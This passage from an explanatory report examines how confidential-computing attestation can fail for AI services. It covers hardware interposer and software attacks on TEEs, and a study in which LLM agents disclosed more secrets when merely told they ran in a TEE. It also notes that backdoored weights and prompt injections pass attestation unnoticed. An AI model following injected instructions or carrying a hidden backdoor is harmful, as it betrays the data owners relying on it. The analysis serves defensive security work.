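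Another weakness is in how a phone connects to a TEE. A valid report shows that a genuine chip somewhere is running the approved software, but doesn't identify the company that has the chip. In a diversion attack, a user trying to reach one company's server instead sends data to a compromised machine elsewhere. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a formal analysis of connection methods, found such attacks on one of Intel's protocols and on a draft standard. Later research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names WhatsApp's service among the affected systems.

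IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, specifies that the attacker must control the network and have a machine's attestation key. The key can come from any machine in the world, and researchers have shown that such keys can be cheap to obtain.

### When the attacker has the machine

In 2025, one research team developed the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks on TEEs, and another developed Battering RAM. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into. Another interposer attack followed in September 2026.

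| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | not compared here | read secrets protected by Intel's SGX on older servers |
| Battering RAM (2025) | under €50 | reached protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | forged Intel attestation reports; took a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | about $160 | forged Intel attestation reports; interfered with protected machines on Intel and AMD |

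The attacks work because of a compromise in the design of server chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current TEEs encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An observer who records enough encrypted data can therefore match it to known contents without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for a language model. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte.

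*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a related gap. The processor can check that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is up to date. The attack prevents new data from reaching a server's memory, so the server keeps using old data. On Intel machines, the attack could then make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

A forged report would lead the Dropbox customer's phone to send the archive to a program that could copy it. Chuang and colleagues forged Intel reports and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They could then run an unprotected language-model service that still passed both companies' checks. Duddu and He's system relies on the same two kinds of attestation.

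Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. An outsider would have to gain both this control and physical access to the machine, but an operator already has them. The attack is therefore easiest for the operator, whom the TEE is supposed to keep out.

#### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes because AMD also considers these attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors.

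In its notice on the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) recommends a stronger integrity setting, available on its newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop found that this setting would protect other people's virtual machines from some of the tampering it describes, but would not stop attackers from forging the report of a machine they had launched themselves.

Both companies had excluded physical attacks in their technical documents years earlier, so they have not changed their position. But many users want protection from the cloud provider itself. *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes the technology as allowing sensitive work to move to the cloud "even without trusting the cloud provider", but also warns that TEEs offer no blanket protection against physical attacks. The quoted statement alone could easily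 lead readers to expect more protection than TEEs provide.

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says somebody might get access to a server through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. It also says the attack leaves no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues list two other routes, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Their device requires only one brief visit to the server, after which the attack runs entirely in software.

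#### Proving who has the machine

Since nobody can replace the chips soon, several proposals try to prove that someone trustworthy controls a machine. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages. A user's device then checks that the chip in the attestation report has such a certificate. The check adds about five milliseconds and stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

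These certificates help only if the data owner trusts the organisation that signs them. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, but a dishonest operator would have that access. A gatekeeper would be safer on hardware owned by a company with no interest in the archive. The operator could then control the software without being able to open the server, and the hosting company would gain little from opening it. The two could still collude, or a court could order the hosting company to cooperate.

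### Attacks through software

*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported two attacks that let whoever runs an AMD server read protected virtual machines without an interposer. Skyfall exploits data that the processor leaves behind when a virtual machine fails to start.

Mior is more serious for a gatekeeper. It interferes with how the processor sets up its protections when the server starts, so some of them never take effect. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls it a "software-only attack", although it uses an add-in device such as a graphics card. The attacker could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. They tested one recent processor and think two older generations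 may also be vulnerable.

AMD responded differently than it had to TEE.fail because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile operator's software. The company lists fixes dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers further updates in November and December.

An operator who wants to read the data has no reason to install these updates, so the user's device has to reject machines that lack them. WhatsApp's app already enforces minimum patch levels. Trail of Bits explains that the app reads each server's patch level from data signed by AMD, which compromised firmware can't forge. This check can't protect against flaws that have no fix yet, including any that only the attacker knows about.

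### Can an agent tell where it is running?

The proposal by Stephenson and colleagues for selling inventions depends on agents as well as hardware. Negotiating inside a TEE helps an inventor only if the inventor's agent will describe the invention there. But a model works the same way inside a TEE as outside one, so its only evidence about its surroundings is the text it receives.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to such text. Ten models each played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked about the invention. Each model replied five times to every combination of ten inventions and four versions of the evidence, which gave 2,000 replies in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (disclosed nothing about the invention) to 1 (disclosed everything).

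| Evidence given to the agent | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that there is no TEE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Told that it is in a TEE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Told so, and the attestation passes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Told so, but the attestation fails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed than when they were given only the bare claim. When attestation succeeded, seven disclosed more than with the claim alone, including Sonnet 4.6, whose score more than doubled. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less, although the evidence of security had improved. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average barely moved.

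The claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half. This is a weakness, because an operator who wanted an agent's secrets could add that claim to the prompt without having a TEE.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their experiment doesn't fully support the first claim. They ran it outside a TEE and simulated the attestation as a tool result that was either true or false. The models were therefore told when attestation failed, so the experiment doesn't show that they would recognise a forged report. The researchers also acknowledge that disclosure is an imperfect measure of trust. An agent might believe that the environment is secure and still hold back details because it thinks that is how people bargain.

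An earlier trial showed signs of the same problem. Researchers had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, and let them propose secret pacts that would stay private if the players reached no agreement. The researchers expected stronger alliances, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances.

Ordinary code can check the signature and release the private data to the TEE only if the check succeeds, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a statement about its own security is true. Getting the model to disclose what its owner wants disclosed is a separate problem, which better instructions or training might solve.

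### Valid reports for unfair programs

Even a flawless TEE would give a valid report for a gatekeeper that favours employers who pay, as long as that instruction was in the approved version. The measurement identifies the program but does not assess it, so somebody has to read the program first. In Duddu and He's design, the owner of a private prompt may publish only its fingerprint. Customers could then check whether the prompt had changed, but could not judge whether it was fair.

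The fingerprint of a model's weights has the same limitation, and nobody can judge a model by reading its weights. If a developer had trained in a back door for favoured requesters, every copy would contain it and still pass attestation. Attestation would also miss a prompt injection, because it arrives as ordinary input while the approved program is running. The TEE would then protect the computation in which the model follows the injected instructions.

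Isolation can even make such failures harder to find. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that many monitoring tools work by reading a program's memory, which a TEE prevents. A gatekeeper would therefore need to produce its own log for an outside party, and the approved version would have to include the logging code.

Every new model, prompt or security fix changes the measurement, so users' devices need an up-to-date list of acceptable values. If the operator alone maintains that list, it can add the measurement of a program that copies the archive, and users' devices will accept it. A public log of approved versions would let outsiders see the addition, and requiring several independent parties to approve each entry could prevent it.
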